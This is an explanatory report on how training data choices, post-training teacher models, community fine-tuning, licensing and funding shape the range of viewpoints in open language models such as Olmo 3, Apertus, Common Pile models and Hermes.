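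A quality filter can increase the proportion of harmful text in training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a filter trained on OpenWebText and found that it kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that other methods had classified as harmful. A community that wants to exclude abuse while keeping its own dialect therefore needs separate tools for the two jobs.

Most measurements of this kind concern who wrote a text, what it is about or how it is written. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), for instance, finds that the DCLM filter probably keeps too little code compared with prose. Subject and dialect are only rough guides to opinion. To test directly whether a filter affects the mix of viewpoints, researchers could label pages on a divisive question, such as rent control, by the side they take and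 compare how many from each side the filter keeps.

### Common Pile and its narrower sources

EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and several universities have tried building a training collection that depends much less on Common Crawl, mainly because of copyright. A legal complaint had forced the Pile offline, which also made Pythia harder for others to rebuild. The replacement, Common Pile, contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources that anyone can lawfully copy and share.

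Kandpal and colleagues accepted works in the public domain and works under licences that let people use, change and share them for any purpose. They rejected works whose licences forbid commercial use. They also left out several popular datasets because someone other than the copyright holder might have attached the licence. They excluded text written by language models because its legal status is unclear. This exclusion also helped pluralism by reducing the risk that a model trained on the data would absorb a commercial model's opinions.

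Common Pile isn't completely separate from mainstream training data. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for openly licensed pages and checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand. It then cleaned these pages with a version of the DCLM filter, using an extremely low threshold that removed only very noisy text.

To compare the collections fairly, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three other openly licensed collections on every test, and it beat the Pile model on all but two. The FineWeb model did best on most tests. The Common Pile model did better on academic knowledge but clearly worse on several tests of everyday reasoning. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile may lack text relevant to those tests, and note that personal blogs, hobbies and sport are poorly represented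 in it.

They also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. The version trained on 2 trillion was competitive with Llama 2 7B, even though its training data repeated some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both on most tests. A nonprofit can therefore make a respectable small model from openly licensed text, but it may run out of suitable material before it can match the leading ones.

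The licence requirement also affects whose writing is included. Governments release laws and reports into the public domain, many scientists have to publish openly, and programmers often share their code. Few people attach an open licence to a blog post about their divorce or their faith. Old books can be included because their copyright has expired, and they bring in views on women and empire that many readers today would reject. Patents are the second-largest source and contain almost no moral argument.

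A training set with fewer sources can still include as many political positions. Common Pile includes American court decisions and debates in Britain's House of Commons since 1918, where socialists, liberals and conservatives argue in their own words. A model trained on these texts could learn the best arguments of several political traditions but little about how ordinary voters talk. It would be trained on even less text from people outside Britain and the United States, because the collection focuses on English. Common Corpus, a similar project of about the same size, covers more languages and contains much less English.

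### Do different collections produce different values?

Researchers have shown that changing the training text can change a model's values, but only when they deliberately shifted the text in one direction. Feng and colleagues used partisan news and Reddit posts, and Biderman and colleagues swapped pronouns. Choosing DCLM over FineWeb-Edu, or Common Pile over both, is a much less targeted change, and none of this research shows that it would give a model a noticeably different outlook.

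Kandpal and colleagues came close to running the experiment that could settle the matter, because the models they compared differed only in their training text. They tested knowledge and reasoning, so someone would have to add questions about politics and morality. Their small models might answer many of those questions at random, so models of Comma's size, 7 billion parameters, would be more suitable. At the training speed that Ettinger and colleagues report, training two such models on a trillion tokens each would cost about $145,000, which a research grant could cover.

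If the models' answers differed by more than rewording the questions could explain, a community could influence a model's values by choosing its training sources. Researchers would then need to give both models the same post-training and ask the questions again, because the public would hardly benefit from the difference if post-training on example answers erased it.

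## Whose preferences post-training teaches

Whether post-training erases such a difference depends partly on who writes and judges the answers it uses. A noncommercial developer could ask its members or the public to write and judge them, but Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative mostly used other developers' models for this.

### One question and three kinds of training

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill people die. Some people put the patient's choice first, while others fear pressure on old and disabled people or believe that killing is always wrong. Each kind of post-training can push the model towards one way of answering.

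Example answers teach preferences most directly. The builder shows the model the question with a finished answer, and training makes the words of that answer more probable. If the answer only sets out both sides, the model learns to do the same. If it supports legalisation, the model becomes more likely to support it too.

In a preference pair, call the answer marked as better A and the other one B. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model with a copy saved before this stage. In its basic form, training increases this margin:

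*m = log [P<sub>new</sub>(A) / P<sub>old</sub>(A)] − log [P<sub>new</sub>(B) / P<sub>old</sub>(B)]*

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives an answer. Only the contrast between the answers matters. If A and B both support legalisation and A is better organised, the model mainly learns organisation. If A supports legalisation and B opposes it, the model also learns to favour legalisation, even if the judge preferred A for its clear prose. This is why Bhatia and colleagues could shift models' stances with preference data only after building pairs with a real contrast in values.

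When training uses rewards, the model writes several answers, and a program or another model scores them. In Olmo 3's version, the training signal for each answer is its score minus the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first gets +0.3 and becomes more likely, while the last gets −0.3 and becomes less likely. A judge that gives higher scores to answers with no verdict will teach the model to avoid verdicts.

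A mathematics problem can go through the same three stages, but a program can check its answer. The builder has to rely on a person's or a model's judgement for an answer about assisted dying, because no program can check it.

### Where Olmo 3's answers came from

Ai2 calls its post-training data Dolci. The table shows the example answers for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, with shares calculated from Ettinger and colleagues' counts. It omits a few small sets that make up 0.2% of the total.

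| Material | Examples | Share | Main source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,813 | 42% | QwQ-32B (Alibaba) |
| Code | 669,352 | 30% | QwQ-32B |
| Instructions with exact requirements, such as a word limit | 356,252 | 16% | QwQ-32B |
| Questions in many languages | 97,156 | 4% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Safety, including harmful requests | 86,224 | 4% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Ordinary chat | 82,856 | 4% | DeepSeek R1 |

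Most of this material has little to do with values. Contested questions are most likely to appear in the last three rows, which make up about 12% of the examples. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the answers in those rows. For the Instruct model, Ai2 replaced answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1.

Ai2 made Think's preference pairs by giving 200,000 prompts to Qwen 3 32B and to a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. It marked the larger model's answer as better every time, without anyone comparing the two. This rule is sensible for algebra, but on questions about assisted dying it favours the larger model's answer, whatever that answer is.

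Ai2 used this method because imitation had stopped working. Further training on the larger Qwen model's answers alone lowered a development model's average test score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The model benefited from the contrast between the paired answers, so if both Qwen models take the same side on a moral question, the pair probably does little to teach that side.

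For Instruct, Ai2 added pairs of answers judged by GPT-4.1. Ai2 sent each prompt to four models from a pool that included models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Ai2 itself, then paired the answers that GPT-4.1 rated best and worst. In these pairs, OpenAI's model could rate one moral position above another, and Olmo would learn that preference.

The reward stage for Think used 104,869 prompts. Programs checked the mathematics, ran the code against tests and checked whether answers followed exact instructions. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, including some political debates, and Qwen 3 32B scored the answers to those. The model's instructions for comparing an answer with a reference answer list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and detail, but not fairness to different viewpoints.

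Ai2's staff also ran informal "vibe tests" on candidate models and chose final versions partly on the results. They almost always preferred shorter answers in these tests, so they accepted lower scores at the preference stage to get them.

Ettinger and colleagues had less freedom over AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4.1 judges chat answers. They admit that they dislike the style that scores well on it, but write that "we derive so much benefit from the attention it attracts". A small nonprofit may therefore aim for the style that a commercial model scores highly, even when its own researchers dislike it.

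### What a student model can inherit

When one model learns from another's answers or judgements, researchers call the first the student and the second the teacher. A student can pick up its teacher's knowledge, style, mistakes, opinions and even name. Ai2 removed answers that mentioned other developers and added 290 examples about Olmo's identity. Its researchers report that keeping a model's identity consistent takes real work when so much of its training comes from other models.

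Ai2 also filtered out reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values" or in which Chinese characters made up 5% or more of the text. Ettinger and colleagues don't explain how they recognised these political values, and they don't list a filter for American ones, although GPT-4.1 supplied many of the answers and judgements for Instruct. Ai2 evidently thought that a teacher model's politics could reach Olmo, and its own staff decided which politics to remove.

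Bhatia and colleagues compared two sets of examples with different questions as well as different answers, so their experiments can't show how much of the change in stances came from the model that wrote the answers.

A student model may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. Students trained only on those numbers sometimes named cats as their favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models, and researchers have also found it in small models from Alibaba and Google. If political opinions could pass this way, filtering the data for political content wouldn't stop them.

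That is far from certain, since liking cats is very different from holding a view on assisted dying. The 2026 paper, as its title says, attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, hidden inheritance should be a greater concern for a community that fine-tunes with LoRA than for a developer that retrains the whole model.

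Researchers could test more cleanly whether a model visibly inherits positions from the source of its training answers. They could have DeepSeek R1, GPT-4.1 and a group of volunteers answer the same thousand contested questions, then train a separate copy of one base model on each set of answers. If the copies took different positions, the source of the answers would be the likely cause.

Researchers can also look for the stage of post-training at which a model's stance changes. Ai2 and the Apertus team released checkpoints from after each stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses them to track other changes. Researchers could put political questions to the same checkpoints.

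### Three attempts at another source

Three projects have tried to bring other people's preferences into post-training. OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write and rate conversations (*OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). *Aya Dataset* (2024) presents answers written by speakers of 65 languages. The Apertus team wrote a charter and used a model to apply it, according to EPFL's technical report.

| | OpenAssistant | Aya | Apertus |
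|---|---|---|---|
| Who led the project | LAION, a German nonprofit, started it | The research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company | The Swiss AI Initiative |
| Who wrote the rules | The organisers | The coordinating researchers | The Apertus team |
| Who wrote the answers | Volunteers | Fluent speakers | Llama and Qwen models, and Apertus itself |
| Who judged the answers | Volunteers | Fluent speakers | Qwen 3 32B, for controversial questions |
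| Who could overrule these people or models | Any developer using the data | Any developer using the data | The Apertus team |
| Source | *OpenAssistant Conversations* | *Aya Dataset* | EPFL |

More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant in 35 languages, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Some commercial experiments relied on far fewer people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) counts 40 in OpenAI's early work on human feedback and 28 in Anthropic's, none of them over 54.

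A larger group of contributors isn't necessarily more representative. When OpenAssistant surveyed its contributors, the 270 who replied were overwhelmingly male, although their education and reasons for joining varied widely. Anthropic's group of 28 was split almost evenly between men and women. OpenAssistant's survey went out on Discord, so it mostly reached people who were active there and may not describe all 13,000 contributors. About 40% of respondents had never contributed to an open-source project before, which suggests that OpenAssistant reached beyond the usual programmers.

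For Aya, Cohere's researchers recruited 2,997 people from 119 countries, who wrote or revised 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers. *Aya Model* (2024) puts the number of countries at 110. Although this was a company's project, it involved more language communities than most nonprofits have.

The contributors' work was a small part of what Cohere released. A companion collection, made by converting existing datasets into prompts and answers, holds 513 million pairs, about 2,500 times as many as the contributors produced. The researchers also had to leave Wolof out of the Aya model's training, although speakers had contributed answers in the language.

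Ai2's use of both datasets shows how easily a developer can overrule contributors. Its data for the larger Olmo 3 Think model included 6,647 OpenAssistant prompts and 97,156 Aya prompts, but DeepSeek R1 wrote new answers to them. The model therefore learned from the volunteers' questions but not from their answers. Ai2 needed answers with long written-out reasoning, which the volunteers hadn't supplied.

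Ai2 raised an experimental model's average score on nine tests from 39.2 to 41.9 by adding Aya prompts to a basic mix of reasoning examples. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and following instructions, so the gain doesn't measure any change in the model's values.

**Apertus.** The Swiss charter has 11 articles and draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. Articles such as those on accuracy and courtesy would suit almost any chatbot, while others, such as the one on supporting fair group decisions, are more distinctive.

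The team tested the charter on 163 Swiss residents, recruited online and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Participants read the articles in random order and rated how far chatbots should follow each one. The results come from the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. EPFL reports average agreement of 97.3%, leaving out neutral answers, though the figures it lists for the 11 articles average 96.4%. The lowest figure was 92.6%, for the article on the limits of professional advice.

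EPFL takes the survey result as a sign that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but it is weak evidence for that. Hardly anyone opposes clear answers or preventing harm, and people in Japan or Brazil might have agreed just as strongly. Residents also had no other charter to compare it with. A harder test would show them two answers to a question about assisted dying and ask which one the charter supports and which one they prefer.

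In a second task, residents ranked the articles by importance. They put knowledge and sound reasoning first and placed the two articles most relevant to pluralism, on resolving value conflicts and collective decision-making, near the bottom. Residents may have accepted those two articles without caring much about them.

In Apertus's training, Qwen 3 32B first classified questions as ideologically controversial or not. It was right on 73% of 800 items labelled by volunteers, though the volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of them. If Qwen missed a controversial question, such as one about assisted dying, the answers went to a general reward model built on Meta's Llama, which didn't use the charter.

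If Qwen recognised the controversy, the team collected answers from Llama and Qwen models and from Apertus. To vary them, it asked the outside models to answer as different kinds of people, including a character based on the charter. Qwen then read the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The team used the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* that Qwen gave to each rating *k* to calculate an average:

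*score = 1 × p<sub>1</sub> + 2 × p<sub>2</sub> + … + 9 × p<sub>9</sub>*

Qwen also compared the five best answers in pairs. Finally, the training method ranked each answer against ten of Apertus's own, so an answer that did at least as well as eight of them got a reward of 0.8. Training therefore made Apertus more likely to give answers that Qwen rated as more faithful to the charter than Apertus's usual ones.

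As the judge, Qwen had a lot of room to interpret the articles. One calls for respecting people's choices and another for protecting their safety, and these may conflict on assisted dying. A third calls for openness about trade-offs, which favours setting out both sides. The team tested Qwen's judging on answers that Qwen itself had deliberately made worse, step by step. This shows whether Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not whether it balances the articles as Swiss residents would.

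The Apertus team could still rewrite the charter or replace the judge, but the residents it surveyed could not. The team planned to invite other institutions and communities to help revise the charter. Anyone who runs Apertus can drop the recommended opening instructions, which include a summary of the charter.

Some evidence suggests that this approach changes the model's behaviour. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that preference training raised scores for following the charter by 22.5 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 21.3 in the 70-billion one. For the smaller model, the team then added a stage in which a judge reads each answer alongside the charter and writes advice on how to improve it. This stage produced modest gains at the larger size, and the released 70-billion model doesn't include it.

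These are large changes, so a public body can evidently steer a model with a written document. But the scores measure how well the answers fit the charter, not how many viewpoints they include, so a model that always gave the same cautious reply about assisted dying might score well.

### What teacher models save, and what they cost

Noncommercial developers have good reasons to use teacher models, and a nonprofit that refused to use any would fall further behind commercial ones. Aya's contributors took eight months to produce about 204,000 pairs. At that rate, they would need more than seven years to write as many examples as the larger Think model used, and few of them could write long solutions to competition mathematics. Ai2 thinks its smaller Think model trails Qwen on knowledge mainly because Alibaba could train its small models on answers from its largest one.

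The teacher doesn't have to be one of the strongest models, at least for preference pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares pairs from small, weak models with Ai2's earlier preference data, which strong models had helped to make. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.4 points higher on average when trained on the weak models' pairs. The method worked with both Llama and Qwen models, so a developer can choose between teachers. The tests measured ability, so a community would still need to check how its chosen teacher affected the student's values.

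Critics reply that using another firm's model as a teacher also brings in that firm's choices. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* argues that with machine-made data, the judge model and whoever writes its instructions make important decisions that data contributors would otherwise make. This objection applies only partly to Apertus, because a Swiss public project wrote the instructions. It applies more strongly to Ai2 when Ai2 always marks the larger Qwen model's reply as better.

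The argument from cost is also much weaker for contested questions than for mathematics. Ordinary chat made up only 82,856 of the larger Think model's 2.25 million examples, and most chat has nothing to do with politics or morality. Aya's contributors could have written 82,856 answers in little more than three months. A community could therefore train its model on Qwen's answers for algebra and write its own on assisted dying, though its members would first have to agree on what to write.

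## Community fine-tuning of corporate base models

A community that writes its own answers to questions about assisted dying still needs a model to train on them. Most fine-tuners start with a large company's model because fine-tuning costs far less than building a new one. How much this helps pluralism depends on how far fine-tuning can change the model and how much power the company keeps over the people who build on it.

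### Whose models people build on

People who upload a model to Hugging Face's site can name the model they started from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used these labels to trace the derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions) of about 1,500 prominent language models. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives came from Mistral models. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024. By February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen had 69%, up from 1% two years earlier, and Meta had 11%.

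Other counts also put Qwen first, but their totals differ. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that found 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama had. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba had already claimed more than 300,000 in August. Differing definitions may explain some of the gap. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* points out that "derivative" can cover compressed copies and blends of several models as well as models trained on new data.

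| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2026 | 942 million | 476 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 69% | 11% | Lambert and Brand |
| All derivatives on Hugging Face, August 2026 | 151,448 | About 32,000 | Constellation Research |

Nonprofit models account for a very small share of these figures. People downloaded Ai2's models 14.8 million times between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen had ten times as many downloads in February 2026 alone.

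*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models, including image and speech models. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Nonprofits' share stayed at about 5%. On their own, these figures seem to show power moving away from companies.

But many of those individuals and online groups adapt models that somebody else trained. Among models created in the study's last year, the largest share of downloads (16.4%) went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages existing models to run more efficiently. Longpre and colleagues consider it valid to credit downloads of a volunteer's version of Qwen to either the volunteer or Alibaba. An assessment of pluralism should credit the volunteer with what the extra training changed and Alibaba with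 the rest.

### What a download count leaves out

Download counts measure file requests, which software often makes automatically. For example, one popular program for running models downloads an old, small Meta model every time its developers test their code. Pythia's 160-million-parameter version had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, nearly as many as all of Ai2's models combined in the period above. Hardly anyone would use a tiny research model from 2023 as a chatbot, so automatic requests and experiments probably account for most of Pythia's downloads.

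Download counts can also be too low. A hospital might download a model once and use it for thousands of patients. Longpre and colleagues corrected for some of the inflation by counting one download per user per day and, in many of their analyses, ignoring downloads of models more than a year old. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their older data. Neither method measures what people do with a model after downloading it.

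Counting derivatives has a similar weakness, because people hardly use most of them. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻, reports Hugging Face's finding that 85.6% of the models on its site have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads.

Even a perfect count of fine-tuned models would be a poor measure of the range of viewpoints, since ten thousand versions of Qwen trained to write better code add none. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced family trees among 1.86 million models, found that models tend to go from multilingual to English-only as people adapt them. Fine-tuning could in principle give smaller languages a better model, but on average it seems to reduce the range of languages that models support.

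### How users choose and adapt models

Members of r/LocalLLaMA often choose models for practical reasons. Lee and colleagues used software to sort 52,518 posts by topic, then read 134 of the busiest threads closely. They found that "purists" wanted either a licence that met strict open-source standards or everything needed to rebuild the model, while "pragmatists" accepted any release that let them do something useful. A pragmatist has little reason to prefer Olmo to Qwen unless Olmo works better for the task.

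Users also switch models quickly. Earlier research by Choksi and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, describes them as nomads who leave whenever a newer model performs better. A community model built on last year's base therefore has to compete with this year's models, even if none of them offers its outlook.

The forum's members share datasets, tests and programs for running models. Lee and colleagues argue that people assemble a usable open system from these parts instead of receiving it complete from a developer. Steep learning curves and scattered software put others off. The study covers Reddit posts by enthusiasts up to January 2025, so it can't show how a parish or a trade union would manage.

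### Hermes and the choice to refuse less

Nous Research's Hermes is a well-known family of assistants built this way. Nous wants Hermes to follow its user's direction closely and to refuse fewer requests than mainstream chatbots. Earlier versions used Meta's Llama as a base, and a later one used ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

Nous's reasons for the change were practical. ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter model filled a gap in the Hermes range and was small enough to run on a personal computer. Nous rated its reasoning and tool use above Llama's, and liked its ability to handle very long documents. None of Nous's stated reasons concerned ByteDance's training text or the model's outlook. Nous, which is known for wanting to break corporate control of AI, had hoped to train a large base model of its own, Consilience. That training run fell far short of its plan, so Nous was still choosing between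 corporate base models.

How often a model refuses is a value choice. Suppose someone asks for the most persuasive case for a party that many voters consider extreme. A developer who trains the model to refuse gives more weight to the risk of spreading the argument than to the user's freedom to read it, and one who trains it to comply does the reverse. Reasonable people disagree about many such requests, though far fewer would defend helping someone build a weapon. A developer who reduces refusals on all kinds of requests has therefore taken a side, usually the more libertarian one.

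Some communities would want a model that refuses more. A religious school might prefer one that won't mock its faith, and a support group for people with eating disorders might want one that won't discuss extreme diets. Hermes could serve them if it followed their instructions reliably, which is the argument for making a model steerable instead of merely permissive. But reducing refusals removes only one obstacle to steerable pluralism, because the model must also have learned enough about a perspective to adopt it.

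### Fine-tuning for a country or an institution

Public-interest projects often fine-tune for a narrower purpose than Nous does. Researchers in Lausanne and their partners at the Red Cross built a medical model that follows the Red Cross's humanitarian guidelines, and they are preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). This use of fine-tuning is promising because the Red Cross already has written values and experts who can tell when an answer violates them, while most religious or regional communities would first have to develop both.

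Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, cites the medical model as proof that people can own their AI. "They didn't ask permission, they didn't rent it", he writes. That is true of any copy on the researchers' own machines. But adapting an existing base model doesn't give a group control over the choices made in pretraining.

SpeakLeash built Bielik on a Mistral base model, so it could choose what Polish material to add but not what the model had already learned. The Swiss developers of Apertus chose the pretraining text themselves, which makes most sense when a community objects to something in a base model that later training can't fix.

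### What extra training can change

Bhatia and colleagues showed in experiments that fine-tuning can change a model's stances even when nobody chose the examples for their politics. A community could therefore accidentally shift its model's politics by training it on a popular public dataset to make it more helpful.

Most of the partisan text that Feng and colleagues used had only a small effect. They continued training their models on ordinary articles and posts, whereas Bhatia and colleagues used finished answers. Training on finished answers may teach a position more efficiently, but the two studies used models too different for a comparison to confirm this.

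Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that as few as 100 training questions improved a research agent (a model that searches for documents and writes up what it finds) at an unfamiliar kind of research. Teaching a model a position on assisted dying, rather than a skill, might take fewer examples or many more. Researchers could find out by training copies of one model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers from the same community, then asking every copy questions that the answers didn't cover.

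Judging by the preference-training results of Bhatia and colleagues, a new stance can outlast further training that doesn't target it but can still be changed by training that does. This helps a community replace a company's outlook, but it also lets anyone who downloads the community's model replace the community's outlook.

A community's fine-tuning adjusts one set of weights, and those adjustments generally can't be moved to a base model with a different design. When Nous moves Hermes to a new base, it has to repeat the training. It can reuse its training examples, but they may affect the new model differently.

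A changed answer is also different from new knowledge. Imagine that a diaspora community trains Qwen on 3,000 answers about its burial customs. It then tests the model on 200 questions that the examples covered and 200 about other parts of the same tradition. These invented results show three possible outcomes:

| | Correct on covered questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
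| After training, outcome A | 85% | 32% |
| After training, outcome B | 85% | 60% |
| After training, outcome C | 85% | 15% |

In outcome A, the model has learned little beyond the examples, since a rise of two percentage points on 200 questions could easily be due to chance. Outcome B suggests that the base model already contained a good deal of information about the tradition and that training helped it use that information. In outcome C, the model has probably become overconfident and now applies what it learned about burials to weddings.

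A test that used only the covered questions would not detect any of this. If the result is A or C, the community needs to train the model on much more of its own writing, such as books, sermons and recorded interviews, before returning to example answers. This is closer to midtraining than to ordinary fine-tuning, and it requires text that a small community may not have.

The same check would work for values. A model trained to defend one church's position on assisted dying should also be asked about divorce, debt and war. If it defends the church's view only on assisted dying, it has learned that position but not the moral tradition behind it.

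### What the supplier still controls

The company behind a base model can influence fine-tuners through the licence. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models used Apache 2 and Z.ai's used MIT, two standard licences that allow almost any use (Willison, 2025). Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a modified MIT licence that didn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Mistral Medium 3.5 also has a modified MIT licence, with an exception based on revenue, according to Tech.eu. That exception might never affect a small foundation, but it could affect a large company that wanted to offer the foundation's model to its customers.

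Longpre and colleagues found that 31% of downloads in 2025 were of models with no documented licence, and so no clear permission for reuse. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports, as a surprising result, that licences tend to become more permissive as people adapt a model. But a fine-tuner usually can't give away rights that the original company kept, so a community that builds on somebody else's derivative should check the licences of that model and all its ancestors.

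A company can also withhold the base model and publish only the finished assistant. Fine-tuners then have to train over the company's post-training, including its views on what to refuse and how to handle disputes. Many people seem content to start from a finished assistant. Seven of the ten most downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion parameters have "Instruct" in their names, which means their developers have already trained them to follow instructions.

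Companies rarely publish enough about a base model for fine-tuners to know what they are inheriting from it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Buyl and colleagues found that models' political judgements vary with their developers' region, so this lack of information matters more now that most new derivatives start from a Chinese company's model.

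Finally, a company can abandon a model family that communities build on. Llama was the usual base for community models in the second half of 2024, but in early 2026 Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* described 2025 as the year that "saw the end of Llama". Meta moved to a new family, Muse, in April 2026 and released an open-weight version, Muse Glimmer, in August. 凤凰网 reports that Glimmer's 30-billion-parameter model has an Apache licence and had 1.25 million downloads by late November. People who had built on Llama had no say in these decisions, and could either keep an ageing base or repeat their work on Muse or a rival's model.

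### Why a supplier can't take a model back

Meta's decision didn't disable existing copies of Llama. In May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was still the most downloaded model in its size class, with 152 million downloads, ahead of Qwen's closest equivalent. Users of closed models, by contrast, can lose access to them. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese article on Mozilla's findings, reports that on 12 June 2026 a US export order barred Anthropic from serving its Claude Fable 5 model to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The ban was brief, but a clinic that depended on the model would have had no warning.

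Communities may welcome this permanence because it means a company loses control over a model, but they also lose control over the models they release themselves. Researchers have described this problem as the lack of an "undo button". If the Lausanne researchers found that their medical model gave dangerous advice about a drug, they could publish a correction but couldn't force a hospital to delete its old copy.

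Defenders of fine-tuning can also point to competition among open models. Mistral, Meta, Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Reflection all released open models that attracted attention in autumn 2026, according to 凤凰网. On one software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, against 74% for the best model. The options are weaker for scientific research, where one of the newest DeepSeek models scored 13% on a test and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

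Qwen's rise supports this reply, though it also shows how concentrated the field has become. In about two years, fine-tuners went from hardly using Qwen to using it for most new derivatives. If they could leave Llama and Mistral that quickly, Alibaba would also struggle to keep them if it adopted an unpopular licence. Fine-tuners depend heavily on companies as a group but much less on any particular one, which protects them against a single supplier's decision but not against several companies closing their models at once or all training on similar text.

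A community can prepare for a change of supplier by keeping its example answers, source texts and test questions in a form that works with any model. It can then try this material on two or three base models before committing to one, and compare how well each represents the community's views and how well it writes code.

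## Money, computing power and whether these institutions last

Communities could depend less on companies by building on a nonprofit's base model. But base models become outdated quickly, so the nonprofit would have to keep making new ones. BigScience stopped after producing BLOOM. Ai2 has released new generations of Olmo since early 2024, but in 2026 it lost many of the people who had led that work.

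### Ai2 in 2026

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 told its staff of about 200 that the chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left too. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf called the cost of doing such work with open models "extraordinary" and said the board had to consider whether keeping pace was the best use of charitable money. He also said all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

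Later that month, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, Lebrecht and two senior researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led the Olmo project. Ai2's training recipes were already freely available, so Microsoft was presumably hiring the four for their ability to develop new ones.

Ai2's funding was also changing. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the institute in 2014, and his company and then his estate funded it. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on his instructions. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual support with grants for specific proposals and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. They said this had contributed to the departures. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and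 mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies. GeekWire's sources were unnamed, but Hilf's public doubts about spending charitable money on the largest models make their account more believable.

Lambert left in June. In his farewell post on Interconnects, he wrote that he never got a big post-training project started after Olmo 3, although colleagues did good work in the spring. He also described scientists who had wanted to be professors but now felt they had to follow the money into industry, and said he had nearly done the same.

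Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, took over as interim chief executive. Ai2 (2026) listed no permanent successor among its announcements from August to November.

### Does Ai2 still train large models from scratch?

Ai2 also gained a large source of money and processors in 2025, when Nvidia and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, committed $152 million over five years to OMAI, a project that builds open AI models for scientific research. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) puts Nvidia's part at $77 million, which leaves $75 million from the NSF. On 7 May 2026 Ai2 announced that the project's new cluster of Nvidia B300 processors was coming into use. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had also returned to lead research on Olmo.

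Ai2 still trains models from scratch. Its last flagship, Olmo 3, came out on 20 November 2025. In March 2026 it released Olmo Hybrid, pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, according to Ai2's newsletter. Olmo Hybrid replaces some transformer layers with layers that keep a compact running record of the text. In Ai2's evaluation, it matched the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on a general-knowledge test after training on 49% fewer tokens, which suggests that good research can make up for some of the shortage of money.

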